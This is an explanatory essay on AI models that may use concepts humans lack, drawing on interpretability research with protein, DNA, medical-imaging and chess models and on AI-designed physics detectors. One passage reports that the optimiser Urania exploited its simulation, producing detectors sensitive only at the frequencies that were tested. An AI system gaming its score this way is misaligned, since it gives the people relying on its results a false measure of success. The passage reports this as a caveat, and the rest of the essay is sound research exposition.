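# What to do when a capable AI model relies on concepts humans lack

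## What it means for a model to use a concept humans lack

A machine-only concept is one that an AI model uses to solve problems and that no human now has. Engineers build modern AI models by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, on examples until it gives good answers. Nothing in that process forces the network to sort the world as people do, so it can form concepts that people lack. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained models, often find patterns that match familiar concepts, such as edges in images or happy and angry sentences in text. Occasionally they find a pattern that contributes to good answers but that no expert can name.

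The usual example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo may have based the move on a general concept, some pattern on the board that people had not thought of. According to the paper, nobody understood the concept even nine years after the match.

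People who work with a model that uses concepts humans lack can try to learn its concepts, restrict it to human ones, or check its work without having to understand it. They need some vocabulary to choose among these options.

### Concepts and ontologies

A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps a person or model solve a task. The fork in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once, is a concept because a player who knows it can spot forks in positions nobody has played before. A memorised reply to one position is not a concept, since it helps only in that position.

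Some researchers use "concept" more broadly than this, and others more narrowly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value is given by some function of the machine. Its examples include "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires". By that definition, every model has many concepts that people lack, most of them uninteresting. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) works with characteristics that can be described in ordinary language, which helps with measurement but excludes concepts that nobody can describe. If a concept must be useful but need not be describable, whether machine-only concepts exist is an empirical question.

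An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Two ontologies can fit the same facts equally well. For example, suppose two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. One player adds up the numbers. The other has written them in a square with rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8. Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, so this player is playing noughts and crosses. They can play each other without either noticing the difference, but the player with the square sees at a glance a threat that the other has to work out. If the target changes to 16, the square no longer helps, while the player who adds can carry on as before.

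### How a network can hold a concept

Inside a network, a concept takes the form of numbers. A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for an input, or for something the model has inferred from it. Suppose a tiny language model turns every sentence into three numbers (real models use thousands). Those numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the space of all such points is the model's activation space. Suppose too that training has given the model one direction in this space for cats, (0.6, 0.8, 0), another for dogs, (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and another for questions, (0, 0, 1). "Where is the cat?" has the cat direction at strength 2 and the question direction at strength 1, so its representation is

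2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1).

The same calculation turns "Where is the dog?" into (−1.6, 1.2, 1). The information about cats is in a combination of the first and second numbers, not in any single number. The second number is high for both sentences. Each direction in the toy model is a feature, meaning a component of the representation that responds to one kind of thing.

A probe reads such a feature from the representation. The simplest probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the representation. To score an input, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, an operation called an inner product. With the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the cat sentence scores 0.72 + 1.28 + 0 = 2 and the dog sentence scores −0.96 + 0.96 + 0 = 0.

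Researchers find these weights by collecting sentences that people have labelled as being about cats or not, then fitting the weights that best separate the two groups. They can therefore use a probe to look only for concepts that somebody has already thought to label, and Hewitt and colleagues accordingly count probing as a tool for concepts that people and models share. Even a small mismatch between the label and the model's concept can make a probe much less accurate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of Othello games. The model represented discs by who owned them, but the experimenters first looked for colour. Probes for black and white discs in the model's activations were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%.

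The toy model is also simpler than a real one because its three directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) also treat a representation as a weighted sum of feature directions, but they expect far more features than the representation has numbers, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. If we add a fourth feature to the toy model, for rain, with the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), a sentence that has only rain in it, at strength 2, becomes (0, 1.2, 1.6). The cat probe scores it 0.96 although there is no cat. One remedy is to read a feature with different weights from those used to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the reading and writing directions can even be almost perpendicular, unless both vectors have a length near 1.

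Features can also take shapes other than straight directions. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Lee and colleagues also list spirals that represent numbers in addition problems. They take such cases to refute the strong claim that all features are directions. The weak claim, that some features are directions, is well supported by examples such as sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. A search for directions may therefore miss a concept that a model represents in some other shape.

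To find concepts that nobody has labelled, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns each representation into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the original from that list. Researchers train it to keep the rebuilding error small while setting nearly all the entries to zero, because they reason that a single sentence involves very few of the many concepts found in a whole library. If it worked perfectly on the toy model, it would rewrite (1.2, 1.6, 1) as "entry 1 at strength 2, entry 3 at strength 1, all others zero". To learn that entry 1 means cats, a researcher or another language model then has to look at the inputs on which entry 1 is most active, guess what they have in common, and test the guess on new inputs.

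A feature that fits no such guess is weak evidence of a machine-only concept. Most of what sparse autoencoders find is unknown in a milder sense. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that a researcher may understand surprise perfectly well before discovering that it predicts clicks on a headline. Some features may also reflect the autoencoder more than the model, because two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting numbers learn partly different features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg got more encouraging results when they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 reappeared in every larger one, though an unexplained feature could still be among the other 30%.

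Some researchers now doubt that a second network is necessary. It was thought to be needed because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes this to flaws in early models and in the tools for studying them, and argues that most neurons in current models can be studied directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If they are right, machine-only concepts should be easier to locate, though researchers would still have to work out what they mean.

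### What humans know and what the machine knows

The standard picture of the problem comes from Been Kim, a co-author of both the neologism paper and the one on agentic interpretability, whose 2022 conference talk *Beyond interpretability* called for a language that would let people learn from AI. The picture has two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows, where "knows" means only that the knowledge is present and used. The overlap contains concepts such as the safety of the king, which both chess players and chess programs take into account. The part of H outside M contains what people know and the machine does not. The part of M outside H, written M − H, contains the machine-only concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study by Schut and colleagues of the chess program AlphaZero, set out to search that region and teach people what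 was in it.

The circles are a simplification. H includes the concepts of everyone alive, so it contains a concept that only twenty specialists share, even though a hospital that employs none of them is hardly better off than if nobody had it. The human and machine concepts in the overlap also probably match less closely than they appear to. OpenAI found a single neuron in a language model that tracked the sentiment of sentences fairly well, and people called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a new name because they expect what it tracks to differ from human sentiment in systematic ways that the old name hides.

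M − H also excludes abilities in which a machine outperforms people using only concepts they already have. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone, but it has no concept that a schoolchild lacks. A chess program could beat nearly every human player by looking far ahead through millions of continuations and adding up the value of the pieces, using only ideas that a beginner learns in the first week. Schut and colleagues list several possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people do not have.

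One rough way to tell them apart is to imagine a person with unlimited patience and paper working through the calculations by hand. This person could follow the piece-counting program down any line of play and see that it chose a move because it would end up a rook ahead. But they could redo every multiplication in a trained network, get the same high score for a position, and still not know what was good about the position. AlphaGo and AlphaZero combine a trained network with search, so a surprising move, including AlphaGo's move 37, doesn't by itself show that an unfamiliar concept lay behind it.

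### Four ways to lack a concept

What people could do about a machine-only concept depends on why they lack it.

Sometimes humans lack only the word for a concept. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which Hewitt and colleagues define as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company, but an English speaker can understand it from that definition and an evening spent in a café that has it. A model might likewise rely on something unnamed that any biologist would recognise immediately if it were pointed out. A word would still be useful. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description might do for any concept, but they ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house from scratch every time one came up, without the word "house" from which to form "houseboat".

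In other cases, people know all the parts of a concept but have never put them together. For example, everyone understands small purchases, large purchases and short intervals, but far fewer people have the concept of a tiny purchase followed within minutes by a huge one, which can mean that a thief was checking whether a stolen card still works. Not every combination deserves its own concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg imagine someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk and who coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort in describing that view, but it doesn't help when the person sees a tree without a sidewalk.

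Some concepts take long training to learn. An experienced radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and sees an early tumour where a first-year student sees grey, and a definition won't quickly teach the student to see it. The student needs to study thousands of films and have someone correct the mistakes. For a machine-only concept of this sort, neither the training nor the teacher exists yet. How hard a concept is to learn also depends on the learner, which is why Hewitt and colleagues think it made sense for the AlphaZero study to start with chess champions.

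The last possibility is a concept that no human mind could hold. An example would be a storm warning that depends on the air pressure at ten thousand weather stations, each with its own weight, where leaving out any hundred of them ruins the forecast and no shorter rule predicts as well. A computer could apply this concept even though no person could think with it. Kim and colleagues allow that much of the knowledge in models may exceed the capacity of the individual talking to them, which leaves open whether a team could divide it up. It would be very hard to prove that any real concept is of this kind, because when people fail to learn a concept, it might only have been taught badly.

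### An invented case: molecule 417

Suppose a laboratory wants a protein that neutralises a snake venom. A protein-design model scores ten thousand candidates and puts one of them, molecule 417, far ahead of the rest. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and trace most of that score to a single feature, number 2306. When they switch the feature off, molecule 417 drops to the middle of the list. They then look up the natural proteins on which 2306 is most active. Biologists keep large databases of annotations, labels that record a protein's family, its shape, its binding sites and its job in the cell, and one of these would normally explain what the proteins have in common. These come from bacteria, yeast and horses, and no annotation fits them. (The laboratory is fictional, but researchers do apply sparse autoencoders to biological models.)

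Feature 2306 raises scores, but the researchers cannot tell from this in what sense humans lack the concept. A chemist might grasp it in a minute if somebody pointed to the right patch of the protein's surface. It might instead combine charge, stiffness and spacing in a way that nobody has had reason to consider, or that would take years to learn to see. It may not be knowledge at all, since a quirk of the training data can also produce a feature that raises scores.

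If 2306 does capture something true about how proteins bind toxins, it could help with other venoms and perhaps with other diseases, but for now it exists only inside one network, where no biologist can use it. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether to give molecule 417 to a patient. A safety reviewer would normally ask the designers why they chose a molecule and look for weak steps in their reasoning. Here the designers can offer only the score. Kim and colleagues worry that such cases will become common as models improve faster than people's understanding of them.

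To teach the concept, the researchers would show biologists proteins with and without 2306 until they could recognize it in a protein they had never seen. To constrain the model, they would rebuild it to score candidates only on properties that biologists already annotate, and accept that it might never suggest molecule 417. To oversee the model without shared concepts, they would leave 2306 unexplained and test the molecule itself by making it, mixing it with venom and checking whether living cells survive.

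## Unfamiliar features in protein, medical and scientific models

Real models contain thousands of features that, like number 2306 in the invented case, match no entry in the reference databases. A missing entry doesn't establish that a feature is a machine-only concept, because the curators may not have reached that protein yet, or may have thought the distinction too fine to record. Establishing that humans lack the concept also requires evidence about the concepts people have.

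### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in the cell. A protein language model learns from these chains alone, without labels for what each protein does. During training, engineers hide some of the amino acids in a natural protein, and the model predicts them from the rest. A stretch that binds a zinc atom needs particular amino acids at particular positions, so a model that detects such stretches will predict the hidden ones more accurately.

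Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, in *InterPLM*. Each of the model's six layers represents an amino acid with 320 numbers. Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features on every layer, then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a large database of protein annotations.

To decide whether a feature matched one of 433 annotated concepts, they used two quantities. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside regions with that annotation, and recall is the share of the annotated regions that the feature finds. The F1 score combines them:

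F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A feature counted as a match if its F1 for some concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched, and the features in a single layer covered up to 143 concepts. The model's own neurons did far worse, with at most 46 matches and 15 concepts in a layer. Simon and Zou repeated the test on a copy of ESM-2 with scrambled weights. The autoencoders still found hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the biological concepts, which is good evidence that the matches come from what ESM-2 learned in training.

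Across the layers, though, fewer than 20% of the features match Swiss-Prot labels. If the rest were all concepts that humans lack, even this tiny model would contain many thousands of them.

The figure depends heavily on how one counts. One feature responds to two positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases, and it made no mistakes on the 45 examples in the test set. But the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so a count by amino acid gives the feature a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted the regions that contained at least one hit, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. The count by amino acid would have left this perfect detector of a well-known enzyme family unlabelled. Simon and Zou also left out concepts with too few examples to test, so a feature for a rare structure still counts as unlabelled even if specialists understand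 that structure well.

Many of the unlabelled features were easy to describe. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins, with the database's notes on each protein and how strongly the feature responded to it. Claude wrote a description of the feature and then used it to predict the feature's response to other proteins. The median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. How well a description worked correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot. One feature, for example, responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a known fold in which the chain winds into a regular coil. Swiss-Prot has no label for this fold.

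This test was fairly easy, because Claude could also read the database's notes on the new proteins and only had to predict the strongest response anywhere in each protein. A description such as "this family of enzymes" could score well without explaining why the feature responds to one amino acid and not its neighbours. Even so, half of the features scored below 0.72. If ESM-2 does have concepts that humans lack, the badly described features are a better place to look for them than the unlabelled ones in general.

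Simon and Zou followed up a few cases in which a feature was active on a protein without the expected label. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. They found the motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro, so Swiss-Prot had missed it. Another feature similarly revealed missing labels for a region found in some protein-cutting enzymes. A third suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule, though this still needs laboratory confirmation. In each case the model had applied a concept biologists already had to a protein they had not yet labelled. This work is useful, but it also gives reason not to read much into a missing label.

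Some features are more specific than the labels. Several respond to slightly different spots around the active site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. A biologist can see the difference in a picture of the protein, so people can understand the distinction even if they have no word for it.

*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder suggestion about another set of ESM-2 features. Some of these help to predict a measurable property of a protein but have no known connection with its function, and the paper hypothesizes that they play a part in undiscovered mechanisms. Their predictive value makes them more interesting than features that merely lack a label. But most of biology is still undiscovered, and when biologists work out a new mechanism, they nearly always describe it with familiar concepts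 such as charges, folds and bonds. The most likely explanation for such a feature is therefore that it reflects a mechanism that existing concepts could describe but that nobody has worked out yet.

### DNA models

Models of DNA learn in much the same way from its four-letter code, often by predicting the next letter. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, has up to 40 billion adjustable numbers, can read a million letters at a time, and learned from the DNA of every domain of life. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with Arc to extract features from Evo 2 and found some for α-helices, the small spirals into which many protein chains fold. Finding these features in a model of DNA is remarkable because the spirals exist only in the proteins that DNA encodes, but biochemists already know them well. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan,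 He and Zhang, 2025) reports that a much smaller model has features for the sites where proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on and off, which are also familiar to biologists.

The usual method of interpreting features favours familiar concepts, because it can name a feature only if someone has already measured what the feature tracks. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, trains a sparse autoencoder and then looks for statistical relationships between its features and outside measurements, such as sequence length or the presence of a known motif. The paper presents the tool as a first step that is not validated for biological discovery. Goodfire was more hopeful when it announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic on genomic models, and suggested that the models' internal frameworks may include patterns "beyond current human understanding". That is possible, but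 finding familiar features such as α-helices and binding sites is not evidence for it.

### Sex and race in medical images

In medical imaging the puzzle takes a different form. People know exactly what the model predicts and still can't say how it does so. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.97. This means that if you pick a man and a woman at random, the network gives the higher "male" score to the man 97% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. (Some later papers quote the figure as an accuracy of 97%, which is a different measure.)

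*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out two years later that nobody had replicated the result. Later attempts confirmed the effect but had lower scores. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports an AUC of 0.93 for a model trained on about 176,000 photographs in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021). The model's accuracy was 86.5%, but fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source. Munk and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans.

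The studies also differ on where the cue is. Korot's model relied on the area around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and Munk's on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Knowing the location doesn't show people what to look for there. Yamashita and colleagues looked for properties of the photographs that people could use themselves, and *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* describes an index of sex built from such measurements. But it also acknowledges that heat maps and measured factors had not revealed what the networks use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, still calls the responsible features elusive and compares the situation to a chess or Go program whose best move nobody can explain.

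People already have the concept of sex, but they lack whatever the model uses to get from the pixels to its answer. The published evidence doesn't show whether this is a look that specialists would learn to recognise with enough practice, or a combination of small differences in colour and blood vessels that nobody has measured together.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals. The general but tacit belief among radiologists is that they cannot do this, but the study did not report testing them.

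Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations but could not isolate a cue that the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the networks trained on the images. The team also degraded the images to see when the networks would fail. The networks could still predict race after the team had filtered out the large shapes and left only fine texture, so that its radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray. When the team cut the X-rays into a grid of nine squares, the networks usually did almost as well with one square as with the whole image.

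Fifteen months later, *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer. The researchers removed the structure of the images and kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. From those percentages alone, a simple model predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced part of the signal to how hospitals take and process the images, including whether the beam passes through the patient from the front or the back. Staff often X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from the front, so if patients of one race in a dataset are more often in bed, the direction of the beam gives a hint about race.

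The part of the cue that researchers have explained consists of the direction of the beam and the counts of different shades of grey, both familiar features that nobody had thought to connect with race. These don't account for the whole cue, since an AUC of 0.77 is far below 0.97, and Gichoya and colleagues still got good results with images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. The remainder may still be simple enough for people to understand, because discarding eight ninths of the image usually makes almost no difference to the results. The cue seems to be repeated all over the image, which should make it easier to find eventually.

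Researchers trained these networks to recognise race. A network trained to diagnose disease may not represent race nearly as well. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a probe to read race from the representations inside a diagnostic model for chest X-rays. The probe's AUC was about 0.64. On X-rays from another hospital system, cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59, while the diagnoses stayed about as good. Misleading cues in medical data are a serious problem, but we can't conclude that a particular model uses a cue just because a network could learn it.

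### An Alzheimer's biomarker found inside a model

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a biomarker, or measurable sign of disease, that came from studying a model's internals. The model, Pleiades, is a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. It was trained on human DNA, including fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and on methyl groups, the chemical tags that help control genes. Prima Mente used the model's representations to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

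Goodfire expected the classifier to depend mainly on methyl groups, because earlier research had linked them to the disease. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

To test the idea, they built a much simpler classifier that anyone can read. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, then kept the 11 of these 2,478 numbers that were most consistently useful. On 25 people from a separate study, this classifier had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 for similar classifiers based on methyl groups and on the types of cell the DNA came from. With so few people, however, the 95% confidence intervals for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95)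 and methyl groups (0.29 to 0.79) overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better predictor.

Biologists can explain fragment length quite well. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and 167 letters is about the length of the DNA on one spool plus the short link to the next. Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve that bends differently around this value. Many of the statistics the simple classifier kept concern fragments shorter than the DNA on a single spool, which could mean that diseased cells package or break up their DNA abnormally. Nobody has shown that this happens in Alzheimer's, and Goodfire accepts that fragment length might instead reflect how the samples were collected.

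On its life sciences page, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Even if the finding holds up, it doesn't involve a concept humans lack. Cancer researchers had been studying fragment length for years, but people had no reason to look at it together with Alzheimer's disease.

### Detectors that physicists had to decipher

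The most alien-looking results come from a program with no trained network. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms to detect tiny differences in their length. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts. They began with a large grid of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters, all with adjustable settings. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so different settings of the same grid produce different detector designs. Their program, Urania, started from thousands of mostly random settings and adjusted them step by step to make the simulated detector more sensitive.

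After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the researchers had 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors, even after they tuned Voyager for the same task. At their best frequencies, the leading designs were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive. These results are simulated, and Urania could exploit the simulation. When the researchers tested too few frequencies, it produced detectors with narrow spikes of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

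Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the AI's first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team took months to work out what one design was doing. They switched off components one at a time and left out any that hardly affected the sensitivity. For some designs, they also ran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot push.

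In this way Krenn and colleagues explained simplified versions of three designs. The general-purpose detector sends its signal through an extra three-kilometre cavity, which reduces noise through a scheme that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The supernova detector uses mirrors that weigh only ten grams. Light moves the mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues describe this as a new generalisation of what physicists call an optical spring. The last design, for observing the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, was the least intuitive. They gave up half of its sensitivity to simplify it, so they explained a less sensitive detector than the one Urania found.

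The general-purpose detector combines known parts in a new way, while the supernova detector comes closer to a new concept. Urania had a list of settings and a score, much like the chess program that counts pieces, and it didn't contain either idea in the way that ESM-2 contains a feature. Its output beat human designs before anyone had the concept that would explain it, and the physicists found the reusable idea afterwards. Something similar happened with Krenn's earlier program MELVIN, which designed experiments in quantum optics. "When we understood what was going on, we were immediately able to generalize," Krenn told Scientific American.

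Quanta also reports that Kyle Cranmer and collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter. The formula fits the data better than the one people had devised, and every symbol in it is familiar. But Cranmer says it lacks a story about how one gets there, so people can write the pattern down without knowing why it holds.

### Evidence that a feature is beyond human concepts

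The first step with an unlabelled feature is to show that it tracks something real. Simon and Zou's scrambled model helps with this, because a feature that also appears in the scrambled model probably depends little on what the original model learned. They also tested features that respond to glycine, the smallest amino acid, where it recurs at every third position. When they turned these features up at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places along. This shows that the features affect the model's predictions, but not that those predictions are accurate.

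Laboratory measurements can help show whether an unlabelled feature is meaningful. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with experiments that measured how well proteins worked after a single amino acid was changed. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. The features in the study already had biological labels, but the comparison doesn't require them. If mutations that silence an unlabelled feature also tend to break proteins, then the feature tracks something that matters to the protein's function.

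Showing that people lack the concept is harder. One approach is to test how well a statistical model can predict the feature from any combination of existing annotations. If the prediction is almost perfect, the feature is probably a "sidewalktree", a bundle of things that already have names. If it fails, part of the feature is still unexplained. The test can only rule out explanations that somebody thought to include. Gichoya and colleagues did something similar when they tried to predict race from age, sex, disease and body build, but their list left out the full distribution of grey levels, which turned out to carry a good part of the signal.

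Specialists may recognise things that no database records, so researchers could ask them to sort new examples by whether the feature is strong or weak. If the specialists succeed straight away and can explain why, they already had the concept and only lacked a name for it. If they succeed after long practice but cannot explain how, the concept is more like a radiologist's ability to spot an early tumour. Failure after a short attempt would prove little, since Adhikari's team needed months to understand a single detector despite knowing the physics better than almost anyone.

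The claim that no human mind could hold a concept needs even stronger evidence. Researchers would have to look for short rules that reproduce the feature and find that rules become accurate only when they are far too long for a person to use. Even this would not be conclusive, because a rule that seems too long to use when written in terms of single amino acids may become short once somebody invents the right intermediate concept.

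## Teaching people a machine's concepts: the AlphaZero chess study

If a model has a useful concept that people lack, people can try to learn it. Been Kim, Lisa Schut and their colleagues are the main advocates of this response, and their best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) criticize interpretability researchers for mostly trying to fit machine knowledge into categories that people already have. Whatever doesn't fit gets lost, and people might have learned the most from that part. They would rather expand human knowledge, and ask AI systems for the principles behind their decisions as well as the decisions.

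A doctor who gets a correct diagnosis from a model can treat that patient. If she also learns the concept behind the diagnosis, she can use it on patients the model never assesses, combine it with information the model lacks, and perhaps notice when the model misapplies it. Go players have already benefited in this way to some extent. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaZero's creators, points to evidence that human play improved after AlphaGo, and hopes people will learn new things from superhuman AI in more cases.

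All this depends on people being able to learn the machine's concepts. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) warns that the move sequences chess programs recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players. Schut and colleagues thought that for world champions, new chess concepts might fall in the zone the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

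Chess is a good place to try this. Players have been writing down what they know for centuries, so researchers have a fair idea of what H contains. Elo ratings can measure the strength of people and programs on the same scale, and programs have been stronger than people for decades.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Before anyone looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, researchers tested whether it had learned ones that humans already used. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) fitted probes to the program's activations at many points in its training. It took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had hand-coded what makes a position good, such as extra material or a safe king. By the end of training, probes could predict many of the concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero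 had never seen a human game or been rewarded for playing like a person.

AlphaZero also learned some of these concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, it learned the value of the pieces first, then quickly picked up basic opening knowledge, which it refined over hundreds of thousands of further training steps.

Because probes need labelled examples, McGrath and colleagues also used a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without labels. People could interpret some of these patterns, such as one for the squares an opponent's pieces can reach. But Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Five members of the 2022 team, including McGrath and Kim, then joined Schut to look for new concepts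 in those layers.

### Finding a direction behind a plan

AlphaZero has two parts, a network and a search. For a given position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who is winning. The search then explores possible continuations, spending more time on the promising ones, and selects a line of play. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a whole plan, so they compared the line AlphaZero selected with lines its search had explored and rated lower.

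The researchers took their starting positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The newer version was 75 Elo points stronger, so it should score about 61% against the older one. Whatever made the difference, AlphaZero had learned it late in training, so it was unlikely to be elementary.

For each candidate concept, they looked for a vector v, a list of weights with one entry for each number in the representation. Let z⁺ₜ be the representation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the representation after t moves of a rejected one. The problem is then to

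minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

The dot is the inner product that a probe uses, so the condition requires each position in the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the position at the same step of the rejected line. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. As printed, the problem is solved by a vector of zeros, which is useless as a concept. It scores every position 0, which meets all the conditions, and no vector has a smaller norm. A working version needs a margin, for example that the chosen line score higher by at least 1.

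Suppose the representation has only two numbers. Along the chosen line it is (3, 1) after one move and (5, 3) after two. Along the rejected line it is (1, 2) and then (2, 2). Subtracting gives differences of (2, −1) and (3, 1), so a vector v = (a, b) has to satisfy

2a − b ≥ 1 and 3a + b ≥ 1.

Many vectors do, including (1, 1), with an L1 norm of 2, and (0.4, −0.2), with a norm of 0.6. The vector with the smallest norm is (0.5, 0), at 0.5. It gives the second number no weight, and it scores the chosen line 1.5 and 2.5, against 0.5 and 1 for the rejected one. Minimising ordinary length instead would have selected (0.4, −0.2), which has a length of 0.45. Minimising the L1 norm tends to produce vectors with many zeros, which Schut and colleagues want because they think of a concept as a unit of knowledge with everything irrelevant removed.

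The researchers found many of their concepts in a layer where each representation has 16,384 numbers. A single pair of lines gives far fewer comparisons than that, so a great many vectors will fit, and most of them will reflect something peculiar to one position. To narrow the choice, the researchers also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it a move or two later. They dropped pairs of lines that AlphaZero had rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary.

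Some plans work by preventing something, and the method allows for these by reversing the inequality. For example, if the chosen line keeps a piece safe that the rejected line loses, the relevant concept is weaker along the chosen line. Like any search for directions, the method can miss concepts that aren't represented as directions, and it assumes that one concept explains the plan when there may be several.

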